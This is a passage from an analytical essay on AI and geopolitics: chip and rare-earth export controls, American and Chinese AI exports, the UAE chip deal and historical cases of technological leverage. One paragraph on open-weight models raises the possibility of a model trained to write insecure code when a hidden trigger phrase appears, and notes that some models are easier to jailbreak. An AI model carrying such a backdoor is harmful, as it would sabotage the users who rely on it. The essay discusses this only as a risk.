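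The shortage has been more visible in running models than in training them. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, so many people tried it that it became very slow, as the company publicly admitted. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem (Mint, *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*). An efficient and patient developer can train a good model with a limited number of chips, but it needs more chips for every customer it adds, so the controls probably limit Chinese companies' sales more than the quality of their best models.

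The chip controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights. A developer without enough chips can let foreign hosts run its model on hardware it could not buy itself. The companies had other reasons to publish, including publicity, so the controls are only part of the explanation. But to the extent that the controls encouraged open release, they strengthened the free alternative that now limits what Washington could gain by cutting off access to American models.

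### Did they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls can point to how quickly Chinese chipmakers have gained share in their home market. A Chinese customer that cannot rely on Nvidia has to work with a domestic supplier, and its money and complaints help that supplier improve. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found that Z.ai had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips.

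The case is weaker than it looks from market share alone. China had made chips a national priority years before 2022, in its "Made in China 2025" plan, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Its government has also kept out American chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell there. A domestic company's share rises when its competitor leaves, even if its products have not improved. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main stage of training large models.

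Output is a better test. Huawei makes only a few per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and Epoch AI thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. So far, the export controls have increased demand for Chinese chips, but Chinese chipmakers cannot make enough to meet it. That could change if China learns to make its own memory chips and lithography machines. American companies would then have lost a large market in return for delaying China by several years. Whether that is worth it depends on how much AI improves in those years.

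### How China used rare earths

China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip export rules again, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

China made its more powerful move in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in small amounts to make very strong magnets for motors. Officials had to approve each shipment. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made an even larger share of the magnets, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Carmakers, robot makers and consumer-goods companies soon faced shortages, and Ford closed a car plant in Chicago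 for a week in May. Most of the pressure on Washington came from ordinary factories, though the metals also matter for AI hardware.

In late September the Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions to any foreign company at least half-owned by companies on the department's blacklists. In October China replied with much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed its approval to export goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, wherever they made the goods. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff on all Chinese imports.

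Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, reduced its tariffs and dropped the threatened 100% tariff. China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year, and promised to buy American soybeans again. It kept the April licence requirements and its ban on supplying the American military.

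The White House also said China would issue general licences, each covering many shipments to an approved buyer, and called this the "de facto removal" of the controls. Two weeks later, Washington had cut tariffs and paused several security measures, but Beijing had not publicly confirmed the promise. Exporters were still waiting for instructions, NDTV Profit reported in *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*.

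### What happened when the year ended

In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a two-month extension of the trade truce with China, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and of China's October controls now run until 10 January 2027. China separately extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January.

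Such short extensions let each side keep its threat ready. American officials complained in early November that China had not fully delivered on rare earths and farm purchases. When Washington issued its rule on rented computing power, China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. Eight days later the ministry extended the minerals suspension anyway, as The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over its excess manufacturing capacity, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). By 5 December China had not taken the countermeasures it had warned of.

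### Was it successful coercion?

China's rare-earth controls succeeded as coercion, but the demands were limited. The controls met all three conditions for leverage. Beijing controlled exports by law, American manufacturers had no quick substitute, and the lost sales were small for an economy of China's size. Washington then suspended a security rule that it had wanted to keep. Under Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's scoring, a 3 out of 4 for the result multiplied by a 3 for the contribution of the controls would make 9, just enough to count as a success.

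In the truce, China mostly traded away threats it had only just made. Its October controls were three weeks old and the American Affiliates Rule was a month old, so dropping both largely returned the two countries to where they had been in September. But China came out ahead of its September position, because American tariffs came down while China kept the April licences that had caused the shortages.

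The Chinese government did not get the main chip controls lifted. Washington still bans sales of Blackwell chips to China, and it tightened its rules on rented computing power during the truce. The decision to allow H200 sales, which Trump announced in December 2025, was probably not a further concession to Beijing. Huang had lobbied for it for months, and it would be strange for Beijing to limit H200 imports if it had used its leverage to get them.

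China's threat also harmed its own position, in ways that will become clearer over time. The United States signed minerals agreements with Australia and several Asian countries within days of the truce, and American companies are building magnet plants. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) notes that the new supplies will take years to arrive. Until then China can repeat the threat, but each time it does, other governments have more reason to pay for an alternative.

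### Why both sides hold back

A lead in AI models does not remove a country's need for magnets or memory chips, so even the leader has to fear retaliation.

Suppose a government would gain 3 units by cutting off its rival's supplies and lose 5 if the rival retaliated. Its expected gain is 3 − 5p, where p is the probability of retaliation, so it should hold back when p is above 60%. After 2025, both governments have reason to think it is. But if the United States built enough magnet plants to reduce its potential loss from 5 to 2, it would gain from a cut-off even if China were certain to retaliate. Mutual restraint therefore lasts only while both countries depend on each other, and both are spending heavily to reduce that dependence.

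The two threats also work at different speeds. Magnets began to run short within weeks, but a country that loses its supply of new chips can keep using the ones it has for years. But a refinery is much easier to copy than ASML's machines or Nvidia's chips. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States is more sensitive and China more vulnerable. China's threat is stronger in a dispute that lasts months, and the American threat is stronger in one that lasts a decade. This may help explain why Washington accepted a truce over tariffs and new restrictions while keeping its most important chip controls.

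A Chinese lead in AI models would leave this balance largely in place. China would still want foreign memory and lithography machines, and American factories would still need Chinese metals. The balance would shift more if either country learned to make what it now buys.

### Taiwan and the Netherlands

Taiwan and the Netherlands hold two of the strongest positions in the supply chain by market share, but neither can easily use its position to make demands of its own. Losing access to TSMC's chips or ASML's machines would badly hurt other countries, but those exports are also vital to the Taiwanese and Dutch economies. American law also constrains both companies because they rely on American technology.

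Washington has used that hold to influence which customers these companies serve. The January 2026 rule on H200s requires exporters to certify that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. Most of that capacity for the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, so an American regulation helps determine which customers get priority at a Taiwanese company. The November rule also tightened the requirements for foreign factories that make or package advanced chips. ASML similarly gave up Chinese sales under American pressure.

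China can also put pressure on them. Its suspended October rules could have required Beijing's approval to export a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese chip containing traces of Chinese rare earths. The Netherlands faced similar pressure in 2025, after its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple, inexpensive chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of parts. Having the world's only supplier of advanced lithography machines did not protect the Netherlands from the shortage, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

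Taiwan's position is more dangerous because China claims the island as its territory. A blockade or war could stop the supply of most of the world's leading AI chips. That gives the United States, Taiwan's main protector, a strong reason to defend the island, but also a reason to want the factories somewhere safer. TSMC is now building some in Arizona. If enough production moves, the United States will be less exposed to a crisis in Taiwan and will have less need to prevent one. Taiwan's government therefore has good reason to keep the newest factories at home.

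## What does a country gain by supplying the world's AI?

Most countries will never make advanced chips or train frontier models, so they will buy AI from a country that does or build on models it gives away. The main supplier could earn income from foreign users, make it hard for them to switch, see some of their data and influence the technical standards they follow. American companies earn the most, while Chinese open-weight models are gaining much of the routine use. Neither government has yet used a large base of foreign users to exert much political pressure, and the clearest concessions have come from a country that wanted chips.

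### Income

AI companies spend much of their revenue on research and data centres, so foreign customers help pay for the supplier's next models. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so more than $1.5 billion came from other countries.

Foreigners account for a larger share of Anthropic's users than of its income. Nearly 80% of consumer use of its model, Claude, came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025, compared with $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage, mostly businesses.

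A country can use its income from AI sales to pressure other countries only indirectly. A rich supplier can afford to lose a customer that refuses a demand, or to offer a friendly government lower prices and easier credit. The US government has begun to link AI sales to federal loans and guarantees, but has not publicly tied them to political favours.

### Lock-in

A customer is locked in when leaving would cost more than staying. Suppose a tax office plans five years ahead and would have to spend $10 million on software, testing and training to switch AI suppliers. Its current supplier could charge up to $2 million a year more than a competitor before switching would save the office money. The supplier's government could also threaten to cut the office off, and a cutoff would force the office to spend the $10 million at once.

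The evidence that AI models lock customers in is mixed. Anthropic reported a "net revenue retention" of about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). These customers clearly rely on Claude more, but Anthropic warned in the same filing that they might switch to cheaper or open-source models, and many of the largest have no long-term contract. One startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save money, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

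A company can replace an AI model fairly easily if it only sends the model text and receives answers, but switching is much harder if the model's supplier also stores the company's data, secures its systems and provides the applications its staff use every day.

### Access to data

A company that runs a model for a foreign customer can often see what the customer asks the model to do. A government with access to this data could learn another country's negotiating position or find weaknesses in its networks. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect. Britain could similarly read other countries' messages through its telegraph cables.

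Anthropic's own suppliers show how this can affect bargaining. Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how much computing power they give it and how hard they try to sell its products.

There is little public evidence of a government using an AI customer's data to win a concession. This is only weak reassurance, because a government that obtained useful secrets this way would probably keep quiet and go on collecting them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists data among the advantages that China seeks by supplying infrastructure to much of the developing world.

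### Technical standards

Standards are shared rules for things like how systems connect and how operators protect them. Once a country has trained its engineers and written its contracts around one set of standards, products that follow a different set become harder to sell there. A supplier with enough influence could also have the standards written so that a competitor's equipment doesn't meet them.

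The US government openly wants this influence. In a press release from the International Trade Administration (2026), trade official William Kimmitt said the next generation of AI infrastructure should use "American technology, standards, and values". When the Commerce Department chooses which AI packages to promote abroad, it considers whether their security follows American standards or comparable frameworks suited to the buyer's market, so a buyer need not adopt the American ones. So far, standards have therefore given Washington at most a commercial advantage.

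### The American packages

The United States now has an official programme to sell complete AI systems abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new name for what it called AI when the programme began. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups behind these packages, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

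Each package must include hardware or cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. American officials will offer foreign governments and companies a menu of packages. The chosen groups get priority when they apply for export licences, and they get help finding federal finance, but they are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a contract.

The terms also aim to exclude China. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern". Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes this as excluding Chinese companies and technologies. The terms are looser for hardware. Groups must disclose Chinese products, which implies that they may use some.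 American companies would struggle to build a data centre without any Chinese hardware.

A government that buys a package therefore makes a small political concession by agreeing to keep Chinese companies out of that project, although it can still use them elsewhere. The department most favours proposals for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern.

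In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the main hardware or the models for a package in its own country. Since 30 November, groups have also been able to apply for help with single deals that cover only some of the layers. Both options make the programme more attractive to buyers who fear dependence, but also make it easier for them to leave. The first packages are less than three weeks old, so it is too early to know how many governments will want them.

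### The Chinese approach

Chinese companies win users mainly by giving models away or charging very little. An employee of the marketplace OpenRouter estimated that Chinese open-source models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones, according to The Decoder. Chan writes that developers from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

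Free Chinese models earn little, but they can lead customers to products that earn more. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets. A ministry that starts with a free model may later rent Chinese servers to run it, and the servers would be harder to replace than the model. But Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home, which limits how much computing power these companies can offer abroad.

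| | American approach | Chinese approach |
|---|---|---|
| Main products | Closed models and cloud services | Open-weight models, cloud services and equipment |
| Income from models | High | Low |
| What makes leaving hard | Data, security and applications from one supplier | Servers, networks and other equipment |
| Who can see the data | The developer or cloud company | Whoever runs the model |
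| What the government could withhold | Models, cloud services and chips | New versions of models, cloud services and equipment |

### Who uses whose AI?

Microsoft estimates that about 16.3% of people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. Use was higher in rich countries. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States ranked 24th. In Europe, a central bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 found that 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly.

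These figures show where people use AI but not whose AI they use. OpenRouter publishes weekly usage by model, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 34.3 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

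The August figures come from *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The others come from two Yicai Global reports, *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In November the two groups together had only 130 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, so the totals probably cover only the most popular models. OpenRouter's figures also exclude the much larger number of customers who buy directly from developers or cloud companies.

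American companies can earn more than Chinese ones while supplying far fewer tokens, because they can charge much more per token. AI Central's *The Undercut*, a commentator's newsletter, lists a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those prices had applied to all the tokens in the November figures, the Chinese models would have earned about $16 million that week and the American ones about $96 million. The real amounts would differ, because prices vary between models and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

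### Did customers switch after June 2026?

The shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter began before Washington's June order cutting off Anthropic's newest models, though their use did grow quickly afterward. Chinese models averaged 11% of the platform's traffic in 2025 and have stayed above 30% since the week of 8 February 2026. Yicai counted 30 consecutive weeks in which Chinese models led, up to 22 November, so the first was the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

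Low prices and better models probably explain most of the shift to Chinese models. By November one cheap DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion tokens, well over half of the Chinese total. AI Central argues that American companies turned to Chinese models during the shutdown, found them good enough and stayed. That may be true of some, but use of American models on OpenRouter also grew in June, and Z.ai's popular GLM-5.2 came out just after the shutdown began.

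The figures cover a week's traffic on a marketplace for developers, so they are even weaker evidence about governments, the customers most alarmed by the order. A ministry's decision to avoid American AI would show up in contracts over several years.

### What leverage is left in an open model?

China cannot switch off open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it would have to pressure their users in some other way.

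Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new versions of their models, which OpenRouter's customers want. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash on 31 July, and within days it was the most used model on the platform. By November, a newer version had replaced it at the top. Customers who switch models this readily would soon notice if Chinese updates stopped, but they could just as readily switch to a model from another country, which makes the threat much weaker.

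Support gives the developer little hold over users, because other companies can provide it. For example, the American export programme allows a package to include an open-weight model from a friendly country if an American company installs, adapts and secures it. The programme does not allow Chinese models even on those terms. American officials may think that China keeps some influence over a model that others run, or they may just not want to advertise Chinese products.

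Chips matter more, but they mostly give leverage to the United States. A country that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips can keep using it if American models are cut off, but it still needs the US government's permission to buy more chips. The United States could also punish companies that use Chinese models, as it threatened to do in July. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable insurance than most people assume, but also more politically exposed.

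Built-in bias gives a supplier country a different kind of power. A developer could train a model to favour its government's view of Taiwan, for example, and the model's answers would have that slant in every school or newspaper that used it. This could change opinions over time, but it gives the government nothing to withhold in a negotiation. Users can also test for bias and retrain the model to reduce it.

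A hidden flaw would be more dangerous. In principle, a developer could train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contained a certain phrase, and users might never find the phrase. This would be useful for spying or wartime sabotage but much less useful for bargaining, because a government that threatened to use the flaw would reveal it, and customers everywhere would stop using the model. Ordinary weaknesses are better documented. Chan notes that American government testers and others found Chinese models easier to jailbreak than American ones, but this helps any attacker, not only Beijing.

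### What the United Arab Emirates got and gave

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best example of a country bargaining for AI supply. On 10 July 2026 the United States moved it into the group of countries with the easiest access to controlled American technology. The UAE government and approved companies can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, the country's main AI company, and American companies that operate there, such as Amazon. Exporters still need a licence to sell such chips to anyone else in the country.

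The UAE had been asking for better access to AI chips since the Biden administration and got it after joining the American war against Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Critics point to another possible reason, a $500 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan and others. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and controls G42. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

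The reported reasons for the July decision concern Iran, trade and investment rather than China. G42 had already made concessions on China to reassure Washington. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and by early 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. These were one company's commitments, and the UAE continued to trade with China.

The United States can still ask for more. G42's licence-free access ends in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or the Commerce Department renews its approval. Export-control specialists had never seen such a condition and do not know what would satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. If it had to sell, the UAE would have to choose between owning its leading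 AI company and supplying it with the best chips.

Chips gave Washington leverage here that models alone could not. G42 can download a Chinese model for free, but it has no comparable source of chips for the huge data centres it is planning. The UAE has leverage too, including its investments and the American military bases on its territory. Much of what happened looks like the kind of trade Wagner described, but the April deadline is closer to a threat.

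### Suppliers need their customers too

A supplier that cuts off foreign customers loses the revenue they provide. Anthropic made an operating profit of about $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If a third of that revenue still came from abroad, losing it would have cost the company about $3.9 billion in sales, nearly four times its profit, though some of its costs would have fallen too. Larger technology companies depend on foreign customers even more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 51% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024, and Microsoft earned almost half of its revenue abroad in the year to June 2025, although those figures cover all their products, not just AI.

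A threat can also drive away customers who were not its target. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June order among the government actions that could damage its reputation and says similar ones could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A bank in Tokyo or a hospital in Paris might choose another supplier because of a dispute that did not involve its country.

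But this protects foreign customers as a group much better than it protects any one of them. If the United States had cut off a country that provided 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would have lost only about $116 million of sales in that quarter, and the officials who ordered the cut-off would not have borne that loss. Small countries could make a cut-off more expensive by agreeing in advance that if the United States cut off one of them, the others would move some of their spending elsewhere.

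## What did technological leaders gain before 1945?

Before 1945, governments tried to exploit technological leads by withholding machines, communications or supplies from rivals. Britain, Germany and the United States gained time and some large wartime advantages this way, but hardly any concessions from other great powers.

| Leader | What it controlled | What it wanted | How the other side responded | How long the advantage lasted |
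|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1774–1843 | Textile and metalworking machines | To stop foreign manufacturers from catching up | Smuggling and hiring British workers | Decades, although the bans leaked |
| Britain, 1914–1918 | Most undersea telegraph cables | To isolate Germany and read its messages | Wireless and neutral countries' cables | Through the war, until radio spread in the 1920s |
| Germany, from 1914 | Synthetic dyes and medicines | American opposition to Britain's blockade | Seizing patents and building factories | A few years for the shortage, longer for the know-how |
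| United States, 1941 | Oil and dollars | Japanese withdrawal from Indochina and China | War | Just over four months |

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain first tried to keep skilled people at home. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad, after the financier John Law had taken a large group to France. Between 1774 and 1786 it banned exports of many machines for making textiles and metal goods. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the bans also covered parts, models and plans, and half of each fine went to whoever brought the case. During the wars with France, an exporter risked losing the machine, paying £200 and spending a year in prison.

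Parliament meant the bans to preserve Britain's lead, much as the United States has tried to preserve its own with controls on advanced chips. Parliament made no demands of France or any other country in return for lifting the bans.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the Board of Trade's records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce. Officials at a busy port could not easily tell a skilled mechanic from a labourer. Smugglers hid machinery in packages, took it to Rye and other coastal towns, and had fishermen carry it across the Channel. Others shipped machines in parts or under false descriptions, and nobody could stop drawings from leaving.

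The price of smuggling gives a rough measure of how well the ban worked. The mathematician Charles Babbage reported in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that insuring an illegal shipment of machinery cost 30% to 40% of its value, and less for large quantities. At that rate, a foreign manufacturer could get a £1,000 machine, insured against seizure, for perhaps £1,300 to £1,400 plus freight. The ban worked like a high export tax paid to smugglers and insurers.

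Skilled workers were often more useful than machines, because they could build copies and train others. John Holker, an exile from Lancashire, settled in Rouen in 1751, brought over English workers illegally and later introduced two of the most important cotton-spinning machines to France. In 1817 the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud toured Britain's largest ironworks, when British methods were probably about 35 years ahead of French ones. He then hired some 50 British workers for a new works at Fourchambault, paying them far more than they would have earned in Wales. By the mid-1840s the company was the fifth-biggest iron producer in France.

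Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery. According to Hansard, William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in June 1825 that he saw no reason to treat machines differently from mechanics. The MP Joseph Hume said that smugglers were already exporting machinery of all kinds and that the Board was illegally granting licences for some of it. Manufacturers were much more worried, and petitioners from Nottingham said that if their machines could be exported, foreign competition would force them to leave the country too.

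The ban also deprived Britain of an export industry. According to Hansard's *exportation of machinery*, an MP complained in May 1826 that England could have been supplying the whole world with machines, but its best machine makers were emigrating to build them elsewhere. From 1825 the Board of Trade could legally license exports. It received 2,098 applications by 1843 and refused about a tenth. It was stricter about machines for Europe and the United States than about those for countries that posed no competitive threat. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

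France's patent law of 1791 rewarded copying by offering a patent to whoever first introduced a foreign invention. Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta (2023), in *British-French Technology Transfer from the Revolution to Louis Philippe (1791–1844)*, studied 12,575 French patents from those years. They found that patents were of higher quality if the inventor was British or had personal connections to British inventors, and concluded that France had absorbed key British technologies effectively.

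Interrupting trade in finished goods may even have helped France catch up. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, compared regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars. Those that happened to gain more protection from British trade built more mechanised cotton-spinning capacity and still had more of this industry in the long run. Critics of American chip controls expect something similar in China, although French spinners could get British machines while British yarn was scarce, whereas China's chipmakers lack some of the most important machines as well.

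### Britain's rising share of world output

Britain became the world's leading industrial economy while the bans were in force, but it kept rising long after they ended. Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) estimated that the United Kingdom produced 2.9% of world output in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. Its share of manufacturing grew much faster, from 4.3% in 1800 to 19.9% in 1860 and 22.9% in 1880, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Estimates of this share vary widely, and figures from Fordham University put Britain's share of industrial production at 31.8% in 1870 and 14.0% in 1913.

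The rivals that Britain had tried to hold back also gained. Between 1800 and 1880, France's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.2% to 7.8% and Germany's from 3.5% to 8.5%. China's share fell from 33.3% to 12.5%, and South Asia's from 19.7% to 2.8%. China's smaller share does not necessarily mean it became poorer. Maddison estimates that its economy was slightly larger in 1913 than in 1820, but its share of world output fell from 32.9% to 8.8% because other economies grew much more.

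France and Germany could hire British engineers, raise capital and protect their new industries with tariffs, but India was under British rule and could not set its own trade policy. Britain's lead therefore did more lasting damage to countries that lacked the means to copy its technology than to its main competitors, even though Britain aimed its restrictions mostly at those competitors.

### Telegraph cables in 1914

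British firms held a near-monopoly of undersea telegraph cables in the late nineteenth century. *Submarine Telegraph Cables* (Headrick and Griset, 2001) attributes this to Britain's advanced industry, its wealthy investors, and the customers provided by its empire and merchant fleet. American, German and French companies competed on the North Atlantic after the 1880s, but one British group dominated most other routes until the 1920s. Even after the First World War, British companies owned more than 130,000 of the world's roughly 225,000 nautical miles of cable, according to an encyclopedia entry on StudyLight.

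The British government planned how to use this chokepoint. In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence approved a plan to cut all of Germany's main international cables if war came, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables*. To prepare for retaliation, the army planned to defend the places where British cables came ashore, and the main cable company agreed to store spare cable and station repair ships around the empire, according to the Naval Submarine League.

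Britain declared war on 4 August 1914, and within four hours Germany had lost its direct telegraph links to the United States. German diplomats had to rely on wireless, which anyone could intercept, and on neutral countries' cables, some of which passed through Britain. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic line to propose an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read the telegram and their government passed it to Washington, helping to bring the United States into the war that April.

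The two effects that Farrell and Newman describe reinforced each other here. Britain cut Germany's own cables, which pushed German messages onto routes that Britain could watch. This gave Britain a great military advantage, but it did not use that advantage to bargain with Germany because the two countries were already at war.

Germany could not undo the damage, and the Allies kept its cables afterwards. But other governments had learned how much of their own traffic Britain could read or stop, and the United States in particular encouraged its companies to develop international radio, which needed no cables. Headrick and Griset report that by the 1930s, competition from shortwave radio and the Depression had brought the cable companies close to bankruptcy. Britain's position had lasted for more than half a century, and radio did more to end it than rival cables did.

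### German dyes and the seizure of German patents

Before the First World War, German companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes and many of its modern medicines. Textile mills in Britain and the United States depended on German dyes. When war began, the German government restricted dye exports, and Britain's blockade soon stopped most of the rest. In March 1916 the German ambassador in Washington reported that an embargo on dyes might put about four million Americans out of work. German officials hoped the shortage would turn the United States against the blockade.

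During the First World War, American companies started making simple dyes themselves, and the British government helped to set up a national dye company. After the United States entered the war in 1917, Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents that could help the war effort. A week before the armistice, it authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. The government took more than 4,500 German chemical patents. Between 1919 and 1926, a body called the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of these to 326 American firms at below-market rates.

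Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested whether this made American chemists more inventive. They divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, using the patent office's own categories, and found that American firms had received licences in 336 of them. They then compared how the number of patents by American inventors changed in the two groups of fields after 1918:

effect = (change in fields with licences) − (change in fields without licences)

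Tariffs and better scientific education should have affected both groups, so the subtraction removes most of their influence. American inventors produced about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field than the comparison predicted. This was an increase of about a quarter relative to the average field's 0.62, although the study's headline estimate is a more conservative 20%.

Germany's temporary absence from the American market could also have encouraged invention in these fields, but French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar increase. American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. When Moser and Voena corrected for this, the estimated effect became somewhat larger.

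The benefits came slowly, partly because the patents left out essential knowledge. American patents in the licensed fields did not clearly rise until 1927, and the full effect began in 1931, about a decade after firms had received most of the licences. BASF's patents on making ammonia described the temperatures and pressures in detail but not the catalysts, and American firms took nearly ten years to replicate the process. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green, and the Winthrop Chemical Company could not work out how to make its 63 drugs even though it had all of Bayer's American machinery and patents.

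German companies soon returned to the American market. In the licensed fields, German inventors received 103 American patents in 1911, two in 1919 and 103 again in 1930. But American inventors had become much more active by then, so Germany's share of patents in these fields fell from 67% in 1911 to 37% in 1930. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* that the licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. Stronger American competition may have been one reason.

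Germany therefore lost its near-monopoly but kept its ability to invent. The episode also suggests that stealing a design or an AI model's weights may be worth less than it seems if the thief lacks the experience to improve on them. Unlike a chemical patent, though, a model's weights work as soon as someone runs them on suitable hardware.

### The oil embargo on Japan

In 1941 Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington had already restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in response to the war Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile did the same. Oil exports were still possible in theory, but American officials refused to release the dollars to pay for them, and shipments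 stopped. Edward Miller stresses in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) that the freeze threatened much more than Japan's oil supply, because Japan also needed dollars to buy goods from other countries.

The American position was very strong by the tests for leverage. The government controlled the supply, Japan had no other large supplier willing to sell, and the lost sales hardly mattered to the American economy. The pressure led Japan to offer in November to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina if the United States restored oil supplies and trade. Washington considered a temporary deal but then asked for a full withdrawal from both Indochina and China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

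The embargo failed partly because the demand was so large. Leaving China would have meant giving up what Japan's army had fought for since 1937, and Japanese leaders feared that further demands would follow. The outcome fits Drezner's argument that a rival may make a small concession but will resist a large one.

Japan's shrinking oil reserve also made a settlement less likely. Japan had perhaps two years of oil and would use about 4% of the original stock each month, so a war that looked risky in December would look worse by the following summer. It also had an alternative source within reach of its navy in the Dutch East Indies, whose oilfields it captured in early 1942. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues more generally that dependence on trade encourages peace while a country expects the trade to continue, but can encourage war once the country expects to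 lose it.

A ban on AI chips would create less urgency than an oil embargo, because chips, unlike oil, are not used up. Chip factories would also be much harder than oilfields for a rival to seize in working order, since the factories need foreign machines, materials and engineers. But leaders who believed that AI would soon decide the balance of power might feel the same pressure to act before they fell further behind. The third condition for leverage must therefore include military retaliation as well as lost sales. The United States could easily afford to stop selling oil to Japan, but the embargo helped bring on a war that lasted nearly four years.

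### Does invention or diffusion make a country powerful?

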